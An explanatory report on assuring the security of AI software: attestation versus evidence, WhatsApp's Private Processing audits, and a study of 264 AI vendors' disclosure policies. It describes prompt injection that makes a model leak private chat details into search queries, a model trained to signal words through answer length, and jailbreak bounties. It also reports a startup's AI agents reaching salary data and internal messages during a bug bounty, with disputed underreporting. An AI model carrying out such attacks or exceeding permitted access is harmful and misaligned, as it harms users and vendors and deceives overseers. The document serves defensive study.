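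The form also set the same minimum for every agency. Crowell & Moring describes it as one of the few standard government-wide cybersecurity requirements for contractors, and expects that suppliers will now have to track each agency's demands separately. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, a former government official, told Cybersecurity Dive that dropping the form was "idiocy". A former Biden official quoted in CyberScoop's *OMB rescinds ‘burdensome’ Biden-era secure software memo* called the withdrawal the Trump administration's first major step back on cybersecurity.

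Opponents reply that a company can comply without being secure. That is Vought's main objection, and the example in Biden's own order supports it. In *SBOM Regs Rolled Back*, Kevin Greene of the security company BeyondTrust objects instead that M-22-18 exposed software producers to liability before anyone had established which practices reliably produce better software. Other critics told Cybersecurity Dive that agencies applied the process haphazardly.

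The claim that the requirement was burdensome is harder to assess. Three hours of paperwork is very little for a company selling to the government, so the burden must lie mostly in the practices themselves or in managing the forms. A commentator in *SBOM Regs Rolled Back* argues that any burden reflects a real need for better practices, but concedes that the value of self-attestation is debatable. The commentator also accuses Vought of inconsistency for calling the SSDF's practices unproven and then recommending the SSDF. But Vought criticised "accounting processes", and someone can favour a set of practices and still think that collecting signatures about them is a waste of time.

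Data could help settle the dispute, but Young's memorandum introducing attestation cited no measurements, and Vought's cited none for calling it unproven or for the agency-by-agency approach that replaced it. ETSI's *Software Security Development and Implementation Framework* (2026) states that there are no accepted quantitative measures of software security, so the effect of attestation would be hard to measure. CISA's validation results would have shown how many of the sampled statements had adequate records behind them. Finding out whether attestation made software safer would also require comparing vulnerabilities in similar products with and without it, and allowing for the possibility that careful companies are more willing to sign.

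### Examining the records instead

The guide that CIS and SAFECode revised in July 2026 starts from the artifacts behind each SSDF task. CIS's *Turning Secure Software Development into a Measurable Practice* describes the organisation's approach as assessment through evidence rather than self-attestation. Lipner (2026) explains in *Secure by Design v1.1* that the guide's content is consistent with the ETSI framework, a technical standard that grew out of the guide's first edition.

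ETSI defines an artifact more narrowly than NIST does, as digital evidence that arises during development and is not made only to prove compliance. A signed attestation form does not meet this definition. A bug tracker is a very good artifact because engineers need it for their own work and would notice if it were badly wrong.

For threat modelling, for example, ETSI expects the developer to hold a written threat model, a diagram of how data moves through the system, and tickets showing what engineers did about each high or medium threat. An assessor can pick one threat from the model, find its ticket and read the code change that closed it. If the threat has no ticket, the assessor has found a gap that a signed attestation would not have revealed. ETSI asks this only of developers with a major investment in their own software, but it advises software vendors and hosted services to treat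 that level as their minimum.

The method has its own weaknesses. SAFECode is an association of software companies, so the industry helped write the test by which it will be assessed. An examination costs far more than a signed attestation and needs an assessor who can read code. The guide and the standard also cover code much better than models. ETSI devotes one short paragraph to the security of AI components, which refers developers to NIST's profile and advises them to proceed with caution.

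ETSI acknowledges that most customers will never see the full set of records, but it considers it reasonable to expect a vendor to publish its secure development process, or at least to show it under a confidentiality agreement. A customer can then compare the process with the vendor's history of vulnerabilities. If the clinic-letter company's process requires a session-handling test before every release, and its advisories report three session mix-ups in one year, the hospital has good reason to doubt either the test or the company's use of it.

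### One practice, checked in three ways

Suppose that before each release, the clinic-letter company runs a static analysis tool, which searches source code for known kinds of mistakes without running the program. The company keeps a list of "shall fix" errors, which engineers must correct before shipping.

If the chief executive signs the federal form, the hospital learns that a named person takes responsibility for the claim that the company uses automated checks, or something comparable, before releases. The hospital does not learn which tool the company uses, what the tool found, or whether anyone fixed the errors. The signer also attests that the company has a "policy or process" to address vulnerabilities before release, but engineers can ignore a policy when a deadline is near.

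An assessor who reviews the documents can read the tool's version and settings, its output for the release, and the tickets that engineers marked as fixed. These records are good evidence that the company ran the tool on that release and acted on the results. The assessor can also see whether the "shall fix" list is suspiciously short. But someone could have edited the output file or closed a ticket without correcting the code.

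An assessor can address both possibilities by taking the source code of the release, running the same version of the tool and checking that no "shall fix" errors appear. The company's honesty then matters much less, although the assessor still needs build provenance to know that this source code produced the software the hospital uses. A clean run also covers only the mistakes that the tool can recognise. More generally, ETSI notes that any finite amount of testing can confirm that errors are present but not that they are absent.

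In the clinic-letter assistant, static analysis might find a fault in the code that keeps patients' records apart, but it would not find faults in the model's weights. The company could therefore pass this test and still have an assistant that obeys instructions hidden in a patient's letter.

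## WhatsApp Private Processing: a published threat model and its audit

An assessor needs a vendor's source code to rerun the vendor's checks, and few customers ever see that code. In 2025, Meta launched an AI service that outsiders could partly check without the source code. WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so only the people in a conversation can read them. But the large language models that summarise group chats often run on servers, where they need the messages in readable form. Meta designed Private Processing so that nobody at the company could read the messages while a model processed them.

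Meta first published a threat model for the system in April 2025, in *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025). Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) contains a longer version; it appeared that June, and Meta updated it in March and October 2026. Summaries of unread messages reached American users in June 2025 as well, according to Dataconomy's *WhatsApp will now summarize your missed chats* (2025). In its profile, NIST asks developers to model threats but does not ask them to publish the result.

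### Assets, attackers and exclusions

The main assets are the messages that users have received or are still drafting. Meta also includes anything an attacker could use to reach them, such as the servers, the encryption keys and the software that the protection depends on. The attackers it considers are insiders at Meta, suppliers with access to part of the system, and WhatsApp users who target other users. The insiders matter most, because a promise that Meta cannot read the messages must hold even against an engineer with physical access to the server.

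The April post has three broad attack scenarios: an attacker breaks into the service, messages leak from the protected environment (through logs, for example), or an insider tampers with a server. The October 2026 white paper has 17 scenarios in four groups. These are some of the main threats, with Meta's defences:

| Threat | Defence |
|---|---|
| An intruder exploits a bug in the service | Few entry points, and a container that limits what a hijacked program can reach |
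| Messages leak through logs | Only approved kinds of log line can leave the protected environment |
| An insider plants a backdoor in the build system | Restricted build systems that record provenance, and review by several people |
| An insider runs an old version with known weaknesses | Expiry dates for all components, and a list of withdrawn versions |
| An insider steers one person's messages to a compromised server | Anonymous routing through another company |
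| Someone tampers physically with a server | Encrypted memory, data-centre security and anonymous routing |

To route requests anonymously, the phone sends them through Fastly, an internet company that removes the user's network address before passing them to Meta. A digital token proves that a request comes from a genuine WhatsApp user without revealing which one. An insider who controls one server therefore cannot easily choose whose messages arrive there. Some features now connect directly once the system has picked a server, which can reveal the user's address to Meta. For those features, Meta relies on choosing later servers at random from a large enough pool.

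Meta's own documents describe few exclusions. Meta puts attacks that need the hardware makers' collusion out of scope, and warns that the memory on its NVIDIA graphics processors is unencrypted. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), by Trail of Bits, a security company that Meta hired to examine the system, has the fullest list. It gives seven scenarios that the system does not try to prevent by technical means, or that mechanisms outside the review address. They include an attacker getting an app store to give some users a different version of WhatsApp, Meta staff colluding with Fastly, specialised physical attacks on the processors, and prompt injection by a malicious user.

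### How a phone checks a program it cannot see

The messages go to a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the processor encrypts so that the real computer's own software cannot read it. The phone then has to find out what program is running there. It does so by hardware attestation, which works like this in Meta's system:

1. Meta builds the software and computes its hash. It sends the hash to Cloudflare, another internet company, which enters it in a public log with a date and returns a signature.
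2. When a server starts the virtual machine, a security processor inside the AMD chip hashes the first software to load. That software checks the hash of the next layer before starting it, and later layers go through similar checks.
3. The phone connects and sends a random number. The virtual machine creates a fresh pair of encryption keys, and the chip signs a report that ties together the software's hash, the random number and the new public key. The chip's signing key comes from a secret unique to that chip.
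4. The phone traces the chip's signature back to an AMD key stored in the WhatsApp app. It checks that the random number is its own, that the chip's firmware is recent enough, and that Cloudflare has signed the software's hash.
5. If every check succeeds, the phone sends the messages over a connection that only this virtual machine can decrypt. Otherwise it sends nothing.

The phone checks only the first machine itself. That machine then checks the ones that run the AI models in the same way.

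These steps let the phone verify that the software is in the log, but they don't show that the software is safe. To assess its safety, researchers have to obtain the logged software from Meta, hash it and compare the result with the log. If the hashes match, they have the compiled program that phones connect to, and they can run it, observe its behavior and disassemble it without the source code. WhatsApp users can also turn on reports of their own requests and compare the attestation and Cloudflare's signature in those reports with the log.

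Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024 for AI requests from its devices, uses a similar method. An Apple device sends data only to servers whose software appears in a public log, and Apple publishes the software images with tools for running them on a Mac. Apple designs the chips and keeps the log itself, while Meta relies on AMD for the chips and Cloudflare for the log. A false entry in Meta's log would therefore need a second company's help. But Meta offers its software only to "eligible researchers", which makes it harder for others to check.

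### The two audits

Hess and five other consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks reviewing the system in February 2025, with full access to the source code, documentation and running machines. A second security company, NCC Group, spent 115 person-days on it in the first half of 2025, mostly reading source code. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) describes that work, which also covered the choice of models and their system prompts. Neither team examined the internal systems of AMD, NVIDIA, Cloudflare or Fastly.

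The two teams reported 49 findings, though some describe the same weakness. Hess and colleagues reported 28. They rated eight high, four medium and four low, and classed the other 12 as informational, meaning they posed no immediate risk. Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28, partly fixed four and left eight unfixed, all low or informational. Bakos Lang and colleagues reported 21 findings, of which Meta fixed 16. Meta accepted the risk of four others and postponed fixing one low-risk finding because of planned development.

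According to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), Meta made the 16 full fixes and four partial ones before the launch. That may not be true of one partial fix, which the auditors confirmed only on 12 August, after American users already had the feature. The first users could read the threat model but neither audit, because Trail of Bits' final report is dated 26 August and NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), the notice that accompanied the other audit, is dated 27 August.

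Several of the high-severity findings would have let an insider read messages while the phone's checks still succeeded. For example, the virtual machine loaded a settings file after the chip had computed the machine's hash. An insider could have added a line to that file to make the machine run a malicious program, and the attestation would still have passed. Meta now restricts what the file can contain and rejects dangerous settings. The tables that describe a server's hardware to the virtual machine had a similar problem. An insider could have used them to add a fake device with access to the machine's memory.

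The random number in step 3 was added as a result of the audit. Without it, an attacker who stole the keys from one virtual machine could have kept reusing its old attestation on a fake server, and phones would have trusted the server. The app also did not check which of Cloudflare's logs an entry came from, so an insider could have registered a malicious program in a test log that nobody monitored.

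These findings are the best argument for confidential access. An outsider might have found some of the weaknesses by reverse-engineering the compiled software, but reading the source and attacking a live machine made them much easier to find. The public still has to trust auditors whom Meta chose and paid, but the published report helps readers judge their work because it names the faulty files, explains how each attack would work and gives Meta's reasons for leaving some weaknesses in place.

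The audits are also much better evidence about the system's design than about the program running today. Bakos Lang and colleagues examined the code as it stood when they began, and warn that Meta may have launched a different version. Hess and colleagues later spent five engineer-days checking the fixes, but did not review the whole system again. Meta now releases the base software for its virtual machines about once a week.

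Confidential access can increase a reviewer's concerns. When the evaluation group METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in October 2026, examples withheld from the public version led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

### What the log and the attestation leave unproved

An attestation, like a signature on a model file, can't show that the software has no flaws, and Cloudflare signs the hashes without vouching for the software. Someone has to look for the flaws, and they can be hard to find in compiled software. Hess and colleagues describe an engineer who alters one of the first programs to load so that it compares only the first 4 bytes of a 32-byte hash. The altered program passes every normal test, but the engineer can generate malicious files until one matches those 4 bytes, and the virtual machine accepts it.

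The auditors thought it highly unlikely that anyone, even at Meta, would ever discover such a change in the system they first reviewed. Meta has since automated its builds and added provenance checks. Outsiders still couldn't rebuild the software and compare hashes when the audit ended, so Hess and colleagues rated this finding only partly fixed. They also recommended publishing source code where possible.

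Model weights and system prompts also have entries in the log, but the public cannot inspect them. Hess and colleagues understood that Meta would show the weights and prompts to contracted reviewers under a confidentiality agreement, but the October 2026 white paper says only that Meta keeps them private and maintains them internally. This matters because a model can leak information without containing any malicious code. In one of the auditors' scenarios, Meta engineers train a model to give a much longer answer whenever a message contains certain words. The answer is encrypted, but anyone watching the network can see its length and learn that somebody used one of those words. The phone's checks would succeed because the weights would match their entry in the log. Meta called the risk low and left the weakness unfixed, though it promised further hardening.

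At the time of the audit, nothing in the log tied each entry to the one before it, so Meta and Cloudflare together could have rewritten its history. Hess and colleagues suggested including the previous entry's hash in each new one, so that two people who agreed on the latest entry would know they agreed on all the earlier ones. In the October 2026 white paper, Meta still describes "a simple log maintained by a third party". Users who trust Cloudflare may not mind, but the threat model should list that trust as an assumption.

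Researchers may also have to wait for the software, because Meta typically holds it back for up to 90 days if it contains a security fix still under embargo. The base software expires within weeks, so phones could stop using a version before anyone outside Meta sees it. Hess and colleagues recommended a firm limit on the delay and, if Meta could not meet that limit, an independent review of the software in the meantime.

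### Physical attacks on the chips

The scheme depends on the AMD chip's signing key staying secret. In the October 2026 white paper, Meta states that defeating the attestation would require collusion with its hardware vendors. That claim was already too strong in early 2025. Researchers had shown that they could extract signing keys from an older generation of AMD chips by briefly disturbing the voltage, and Hess and colleagues found that anyone could download keys taken from compromised chips. At the time, WhatsApp accepted an attestation from any genuine AMD chip, wherever it was. A Meta insider could therefore have used a downloaded key to impersonate a protected server without AMD's help.

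Meta responded by publishing the identities of its authorised servers in an external log. Hess and colleagues still rated the finding as partly fixed, and Meta plans a stronger check. The two audit teams disagreed about how much protection the log provides. Bakos Lang and colleagues considered hardware attacks infeasible as long as the log included device identities, because an attacker would need physical access, special tools, rare skills and possibly luck. Hess and colleagues wanted much more, including tamper-evident seals and switches that erase the keys by cutting the power when someone opens a server's case.

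Later research supports the more cautious view. By April 2026, Trail of Bits could cite newly published physical attacks on both AMD's and Intel's protected-computing technology. A list of authorised chips stops an attacker from using a key stolen from somebody else's server, but it does not stop an insider from attacking a server on the list. The insider would still have to work on the machine unnoticed inside a Meta data centre. The white paper mentions "industry standard" physical security but gives no details, so outsiders cannot judge how hard that would be.

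Meta's threat model included physical attacks from the start. Anonymous routing also limits the damage from such an attack, since an insider who broke into one server would get messages only from whoever happened to connect to it. The published attacks therefore undermine the sentence about collusion more than they undermine the design. Meta has revised the document twice, but it kept that sentence, named none of the published attacks and did not list its changes, so readers cannot tell whether it ever reconsidered the assumption.

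The same problem is clearer with prompt injection. In the white paper's list of threats, Meta reasons that prompt injection cannot expose messages to outsiders because features built on the system share no data with anyone else. But a later chapter describes an optional web search. When a user asks the AI about recent news, the model may write a search query based on the conversation and send it, unencrypted, to Meta's ordinary servers and then to a search engine.

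Someone could hide an instruction in a message that makes the model put private details into the query. Meta allows up to five queries of 100 characters for each request, so up to 500 characters could leak. It doesn't attach the user's identity to the queries, and users can see them or turn the feature off. Meta gives prompt injection as a reason for the limit, so its engineers evidently considered the risk when they built the feature, but the list of threats still has the old reasoning.

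### What a threat model should record

Both the contents and the gaps of Meta's documents help show what a useful threat model contains. The table applies these lessons to the clinic-letter company from the earlier sections, using invented entries.

| Part | Example entry | Who can safely see it |
|---|---|---|
| Date and version | "Version 4, 2 March 2026. Changes since version 3: web search added, threats 7 and 12 revised" | Anyone |
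| Assets | Patients' letters, doctors' passwords, the model's weights | Anyone |
| Attackers | A company employee, a patient who hides instructions in a letter, a thief with a doctor's password | Anyone |
| Assumptions | "Nobody has published a way to extract the signing key from the chips we use" | Anyone |
| Exclusions | "We do not protect letters after a doctor prints them" | Anyone, with rare exceptions |
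| Tests and fixes | "Threat 7: test failed 4 March, fix released 9 March, test passed 10 March" | Auditors at first, anyone after the fix |
| Reasons to update | A new feature that sends data elsewhere, a published attack on an assumption, a security incident, or a year without review | Anyone |

The company should word its assumptions so that someone could prove them wrong. "Our hardware is secure" is too vague to test. If a researcher published such an attack, the assumption in the table would fail, and the company would clearly have to revise its threat model. Meta promises to update its white paper as threats evolve, but doesn't commit to a review after any particular event.

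Meta's white paper would have been much more useful if it had linked the threats it lists to test results. Its scenarios include old attestations and outdated software, and the auditors found that attackers could exploit both. The list of threats has no references to those findings, so readers have to match it to two long audit reports themselves. A finding number and a date beside each threat would show them which defences someone had tested and which Meta had only described.

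Most of a threat model seems safe to publish. An attacker gains little from learning that Meta worries about its own engineers, and the auditors published detailed attacks once Meta had fixed the weaknesses. The company should hold back details of serious unfixed weaknesses, the names of people with access to the servers, and the exact conditions that set off an alarm. It should also keep the serial numbers on tamper-evident seals secret, because an intruder who knew them could copy the seals.

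Publishing exclusions takes more judgement, because an attacker can learn from them what is unprotected. But customers need the exclusions more than any other part of the threat model, because they have to cover those risks themselves. The hospital can lock up its printed letters only if it knows that the company's protection stops at the printer. If an attacker could exploit an exclusion immediately, such as a server room with no alarm, the company should tell its customers about it in confidence.

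## Disclosure policies at 264 AI vendors

The exclusions in a disclosure policy also matter, because they list the weaknesses a vendor does not want reported. If a researcher finds that text hidden in a patient's letter can steer the clinic-letter assistant, the company's policy should make clear whether it accepts such reports, where to send them and what happens next. These policies are public, so anyone can compare them. Three researchers at the University of Edinburgh did this for 264 AI vendors.

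### The July 2026 guide

CISA and its partner agencies wrote their July 2026 guide for software makers and online services in general, and it gives no separate advice on AI. They recommend that a vendor publish its policy on its website and accept reports from people of any age or nationality, except those under government sanctions. The policy should name the systems researchers may test, the methods they may use, the minimum a report must contain and a secure way to send it. The agencies also suggest accepting anonymous reports and listing contact details in security.txt, a standard website file that people and programs can read.

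The agencies want the scope to be as wide as possible, since attackers ignore a vendor's boundaries. But the agencies also want researchers to exploit a weakness only as far as they need to confirm it. A policy can ban installing malware, copying or deleting data, and entering a system repeatedly. Vendors should avoid blanket non-disclosure agreements, which could stop a researcher from warning the public about a weakness the vendor never fixes.

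During triage, staff should judge the risk to the product and its users without assuming that customers have followed the vendor's security advice. If the risk is high enough, staff should fix the weakness before working on new features. If the same class of weakness keeps returning, they should formally notify senior leadership, with figures that show the trend.

The agencies ask that an advisory include the CVE identifier and any temporary protections, in addition to the usual contents. They also recommend a machine-readable format, so that a hospital's software can automatically compare new advisories with its inventory. Automatic comparison would work less well for hosted AI, because the hospital has no version number to compare.

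The policy can set a fixed embargo period, a minimum or maximum, or a default from which the two sides negotiate. The agencies accept extensions for building and testing a fix, but warn that long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk, because attackers may find the same weakness independently and every extra person who knows about it could leak it. Anthropic gave a similar reason for shortening its disclosure deadlines starting in January 2027, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026).

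### How the Edinburgh team read the policies

Piao, Li and Woods (2025) made the fullest comparison of vendors' policies in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, the final version of which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They took their vendors from the market-research company Gartner's lists of AI products in nine categories, counting each company once. They then looked for a way to report vulnerabilities to each vendor by searching security.txt files, the vendors' websites, search engines and three platforms that run bug bounties, which pay for valid reports.

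The researchers found no disclosure policy for 96 of the 264 vendors. They collected 168 documents from the rest, ranging from detailed bounty rules to a line or two with an email address. They used the documents' headings to sort the text into 15 elements, such as scope, rewards and safe harbour. Only 48 vendors mentioned AI-related vulnerabilities, and the researchers extracted 422 passages from those vendors' policies for closer study.

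Two of the researchers separately labelled the same 100 randomly chosen passages. Their agreement score, called Cohen's kappa, was 0.816. The score corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For example, if the two readers would have chosen the same label 20% of the time by chance, a score of 0.816 would mean that they agreed on about 85% of the passages. Another careful reader would therefore probably label most of them the same way. One researcher labelled the remaining passages alone.

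### What the policies cover

Piao and colleagues found that 36% of the vendors had no reporting channel. Another 8% gave only a contact address, 16% had a disclosure policy without rewards, and 40% ran a bug bounty. Only 18% of the vendors mentioned AI risks.

The table shows how the policies treated some common weaknesses. Its percentages are calculated from the paper's counts, because the paper's text gives slightly different percentages in places.

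| Weakness | Policies that accept it, out of those that mention it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 of 9 | 100% |
| Model extraction (stealing or copying a model) | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| Data poisoning | 6 of 7 | 86% |
| Adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 10 of 14 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 of 22 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety rules) | 3 of 11 | 27% |
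| Hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) | 1 of 7 | 14% |

Nine of the ten policies that mention model extraction accept reports of it, but those nine vendors make up only about 3% of the 264 sampled. With counts this small, a policy change at one vendor could move a percentage by 10 points or more.

Vendors were most willing to accept weaknesses described by their consequences, such as access to another customer's data. A researcher can often describe the same weakness in more than one way. If hidden text makes the clinic-letter assistant reveal another patient's record, the researcher could report it as prompt injection or as unauthorised access to data, and the vendor would probably be more willing to accept the second description.

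Coverage also varied widely by vendor type. Among model providers, 48% mentioned AI vulnerabilities and only 8% had no reporting channel. At the other extreme, 68% of companies selling data science and machine learning platforms had no channel. Piao and colleagues suggest that attackers may find those platforms harder to reach than a chatbot on the open internet.

A hospital usually buys from a company that builds on someone else's model, so it may depend on a vendor whose disclosure policy is much less detailed than the model provider's. A researcher may also not know which of the two companies to contact. Piao and colleagues recommend that the company selling the application either forward relevant reports to the model provider or name the provider and link to its policy.

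Policies that mentioned AI were also more likely to promise a response time (65%, compared with 31% of policies that did not mention AI) and to include a safe harbour (67%, compared with 18%). Mentioning AI may not be the reason, since vendors with more experience of handling reports tend to write longer policies.

### Silence, incidents and conduct

Piao and colleagues classed 46 of the vendors as proactive, 115 as silent on AI, and 103 as restrictive. The proactive vendors gave researchers some guidance on AI reports. Only seven of the restrictive vendors explicitly refused AI reports, and the other 96 were the companies with no disclosure channel.

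A vendor whose disclosure policy omits AI vulnerabilities may still fix them. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, did not mention AI vulnerabilities in its policy, but it had fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run programs on a user's computer. A researcher who read only the policy could not have known that Cursor would take such a report seriously.

The team also compared the policies with public reports of harm. They collected 1,130 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which gathers cases from journalists, users and researchers, but could match only 320 to vendors in their sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of these incidents, while only 5% of the vendors accepted reports of such problems.

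This gap is real but probably smaller than it looks. Journalists are far more likely to cover a chatbot's offensive answer than a stolen password that the vendor quietly replaced, so the database contains too few technical weaknesses. Many of the incidents are also not security incidents in the usual sense. The comparison still shows that people who suffer the most widely reported harms often have no formal way to report them.

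Piao and colleagues analysed documents and did not submit test reports, so they could not measure how vendors behave. A vendor might answer much later than its policy promises, or answer quickly without having a policy. The researchers also could not see private bounty programmes or internal testing. They cite an earlier team that told several makers of language software about an attack using invisible characters. That team received little response, and most of the companies did not fix the weakness at the time.

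### Why vendors exclude jailbreaks

Among the vendors whose policies explained their exclusions, eight cited a lack of demonstrable harm, the most common reason. Seven said the model was behaving as expected, five said the behaviour could not be reproduced reliably, four said the risk was low, and two said they could not patch the behaviour.

Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. OpenAI wrote that problems with a model's behaviour are not separate vulnerabilities it can fix directly, and that addressing them often takes substantial research. These are reasonable objections to paying for every jailbreak. Getting a chatbot to swear harms nobody, and a programme that paid for such reports would receive thousands of them.

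Google's argument is much weaker when the user is the attacker. If someone uses a jailbreak in their own session to get instructions for making a weapon, the victims are other people. The essay *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* argues that Google should probably reward jailbreaks that produce dangerous information.

Vendors have also found ways to deal with reproducibility. Anthropic's *Expanding Our Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2024) offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak, meaning one that gets a model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions. This definition replaces a vague claim that the model is unsafe with a test that has a clear result, and it excludes the many jailbreaks that work only once or produce nothing dangerous.

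Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least track unsafe output through a dedicated channel, though they do not ask vendors to include it in their security programmes. This seems right, because a vendor can count jailbreaks even if it refuses to pay for most of them. Without a count, it may not notice that one method has suddenly started working on every product.

### The rules at four large vendors

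OpenAI has changed its policy since Piao and colleagues placed it among eight vendors that sent AI problems to a separate channel without rewards. In March 2026, it opened a public Safety Bug Bounty alongside its security programme (OpenAI, 2026). The bounty accepts prompt injections that hijack a user's AI agent, a system that acts on the user's behalf, and cause a harmful action or leak private information, provided the attack works at least 50% of the time.

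OpenAI's public programme still excludes jailbreaks, though the company occasionally runs private campaigns on particular dangers, such as biological risks. It may also reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have specific remedies. The 50% threshold makes reports easier to verify, but it is high for a weakness that an attacker can try to exploit many times. An attack that works one time in ten has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts.

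According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, one part of Anthropic's bounty covers technical flaws in the company's systems, and the other, which is invitation-only, rewards universal jailbreaks. Anthropic said in its 2024 announcement that it planned to open the jailbreak programme more broadly. It also invited anyone to send other concerns about a model's safety to a separate email address.

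In the Edinburgh study, Google's rules had a dedicated channel for reporting abuse risks, and Google described these risks as often inherent to a product's features. According to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, Google pays for reports of sensitive information leaks and of attacks that disrupt an AI service for other users, and it pays more when the product is more important. It pays nothing for reports of jailbreaks or hallucinations.

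Microsoft changed its rules on AI more often than any other vendor in the study. According to the guide *AI and LLM Security Testing for Bug Bounties*, it has widened its bounty programme from Bing Chat to all its Copilot products. Microsoft also had a separate table for rating the severity of AI weaknesses. Such a table lets researchers see in advance how the company is likely to rate a finding, which makes a surprising decision easier to challenge.

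### Safe harbour for AI research

An ordinary safe harbour addresses anti-hacking laws by treating research that follows the vendor's disclosure policy as authorised. AI researchers may also break the vendor's terms of service, because testing a model's safety rules often means asking for things those terms prohibit. In an earlier policy brief, Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reported that companies often blocked safety research through restrictive terms or suspended researchers who reported flaws. None of the seven leading developers it examined offered comprehensive protection.

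In January 2026, HackerOne, one of the largest bounty platforms, published the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, standard wording that vendors can adopt to address this problem. A vendor that adopts it promises to exempt good-faith research, on a limited basis, from terms of service that would interfere with the research. The vendor also promises not to sue or report the researcher, even for bypassing technical protections on the AI system. If someone else takes legal action against the researcher, the vendor will, on request, take steps to make known that the research was done in good faith.

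The statement defines good-faith research as testing that aims to find or correct a flaw, takes care to avoid harm, and uses the results mainly to make the system or its users safer. Withholding findings until the vendor pays, taking sensitive data, and copying a model to build a competitor may fall outside the definition. The statement does not expressly promise to keep a researcher's account open, so a vendor adopting it would do well to add that promise.

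The statement also protects only research on the adopter's own AI systems, as Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* reports. If a researcher tests the clinic-letter assistant, the company cannot give permission on behalf of the suppliers of its model, cloud servers or email software. The researcher may not know which parts of the system belong to which company.

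### Anthropic and Cathedral

A dispute in October 2026 showed how much can depend on that boundary. Cathedral, a startup that sells AI security tools, told Anthropic that its researchers had entered Anthropic's internal systems while taking part in the company's bug bounty. According to Inc. Russia's summary of a Washington Post report, they spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software, then turned to business software from other companies. Cathedral's AI agents found a way in after less than 12 hours. They reached meeting transcripts, salary details and internal messages.

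Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems and accessed some customers' contact details. It said the researchers had not reached customers' conversations, program code or model weights. Its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day.

Anthropic and Cathedral disagree about whether Cathedral followed the rules. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of failing to disclose everything it did inside the systems and of exaggerating the implications for national security. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with normal research practice. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings, considered them serious, and thought Anthropic could have managed its outside software suppliers better.

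Stamos's assessment does not settle whether Cathedral broke the rules, because a researcher can find a serious weakness and still go too far in proving it. The public has only the companies' competing descriptions. Resolving the dispute would require comparing Cathedral's record of its agents' actions with the access logs of Anthropic and its suppliers. If the logs showed files that Cathedral had opened but not reported, Anthropic's complaint would be justified.

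HackerOne's AI statement would probably not have helped, because Cathedral got in through ordinary business software made by other companies. The July 2026 guide partly supports both sides, since it favours a wide scope that lets researchers behave like real attackers but tells them to stop once they have confirmed a weakness. An AI agent can open hundreds of files before a person checks what it has found. Policies should therefore say whether researchers may use agents and, if so, require a complete log of the agents' actions.

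### What the intake log should record

A vendor's log of incoming reports could show whether it follows its policy. For each one, the vendor should record when it received the report, what it decided and why, and what happened next. The table gives invented entries for the clinic-letter company after a researcher reports that hidden text in a letter can make the assistant leave out a patient's allergies.

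| Field | Example entry | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt time | "Report 118 received 4 May 2026, 14:10. Receipt sent 14:11" | Whether the time matches the researcher's copy |
| Scope decision and reason | "Accepted 6 May under policy version 3, because hidden text changes a medical letter" | Whether the policy in force that day supports the decision |
| Severity | "Medium on 6 May, raised to high on 12 May. 14 of 20 attempts removed the allergies" | Whether the same test gives a similar result |
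| Owner | "Security lead until 12 May, then head of the model team" | Who was responsible during any delay |
| Outcome | "Filter added 20 May. 1 of 200 attempts still succeeded. Doctors warned to check allergies" | Whether the test results and the warning exist |
| Appeal | "Researcher disputed severity 9 May. Second reviewer agreed 12 May" | Whether someone new reviewed the decision |

The reason for the scope decision matters most when the company rejects a report. "Out of scope" is too vague, because it could mean that the policy excludes jailbreaks, that the weakness belongs to another company or that the reviewer misunderstood the report. A good entry would cite the applicable clause and the facts that bring the report under it. The researcher should receive the same explanation, since an appeal is difficult without one.

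A report should also keep the same number when it moves between teams. For instance, OpenAI may transfer reports between its safety and security programmes, and other vendors may need to forward a report to a model provider. If each transfer creates a new ticket, the vendor can appear to answer every ticket promptly while the researcher waits for months. Staff should add corrections as new entries without changing the old ones, so that an auditor can see when a decision changed.

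The full log has to stay private while it describes weaknesses that attackers could still exploit. It may also contain researchers' names, and GitHub promises in its bounty terms not to share those with a third party without written permission. But each researcher could see the entries for their own reports, and an auditor could see the whole log under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor could pick 20 rejected reports at random and repeat the tests, which would reveal mistaken rejections that nobody had appealed.

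### Figures that vendors could publish

The July 2026 guide advises vendors to measure response times and the number and quality of outside reports, and to give senior managers regular findings. It does not ask them to publish these figures. Vendors could safely publish most of them twice a year, with separate totals for ordinary software bugs and weaknesses in model behaviour:

- The number of reports received, and how many were valid, duplicates, out of scope or impossible to reproduce.
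- The share that received a personal reply within the time promised in the policy.
- The median time from receipt to a decision, and from receipt to a fix or other protection.
- The number still open after 30, 90 and 180 days.
- The number of valid reports that ended in a fix, a partial protection or a decision to accept the risk.
- The number of appeals, and how many changed the original decision.

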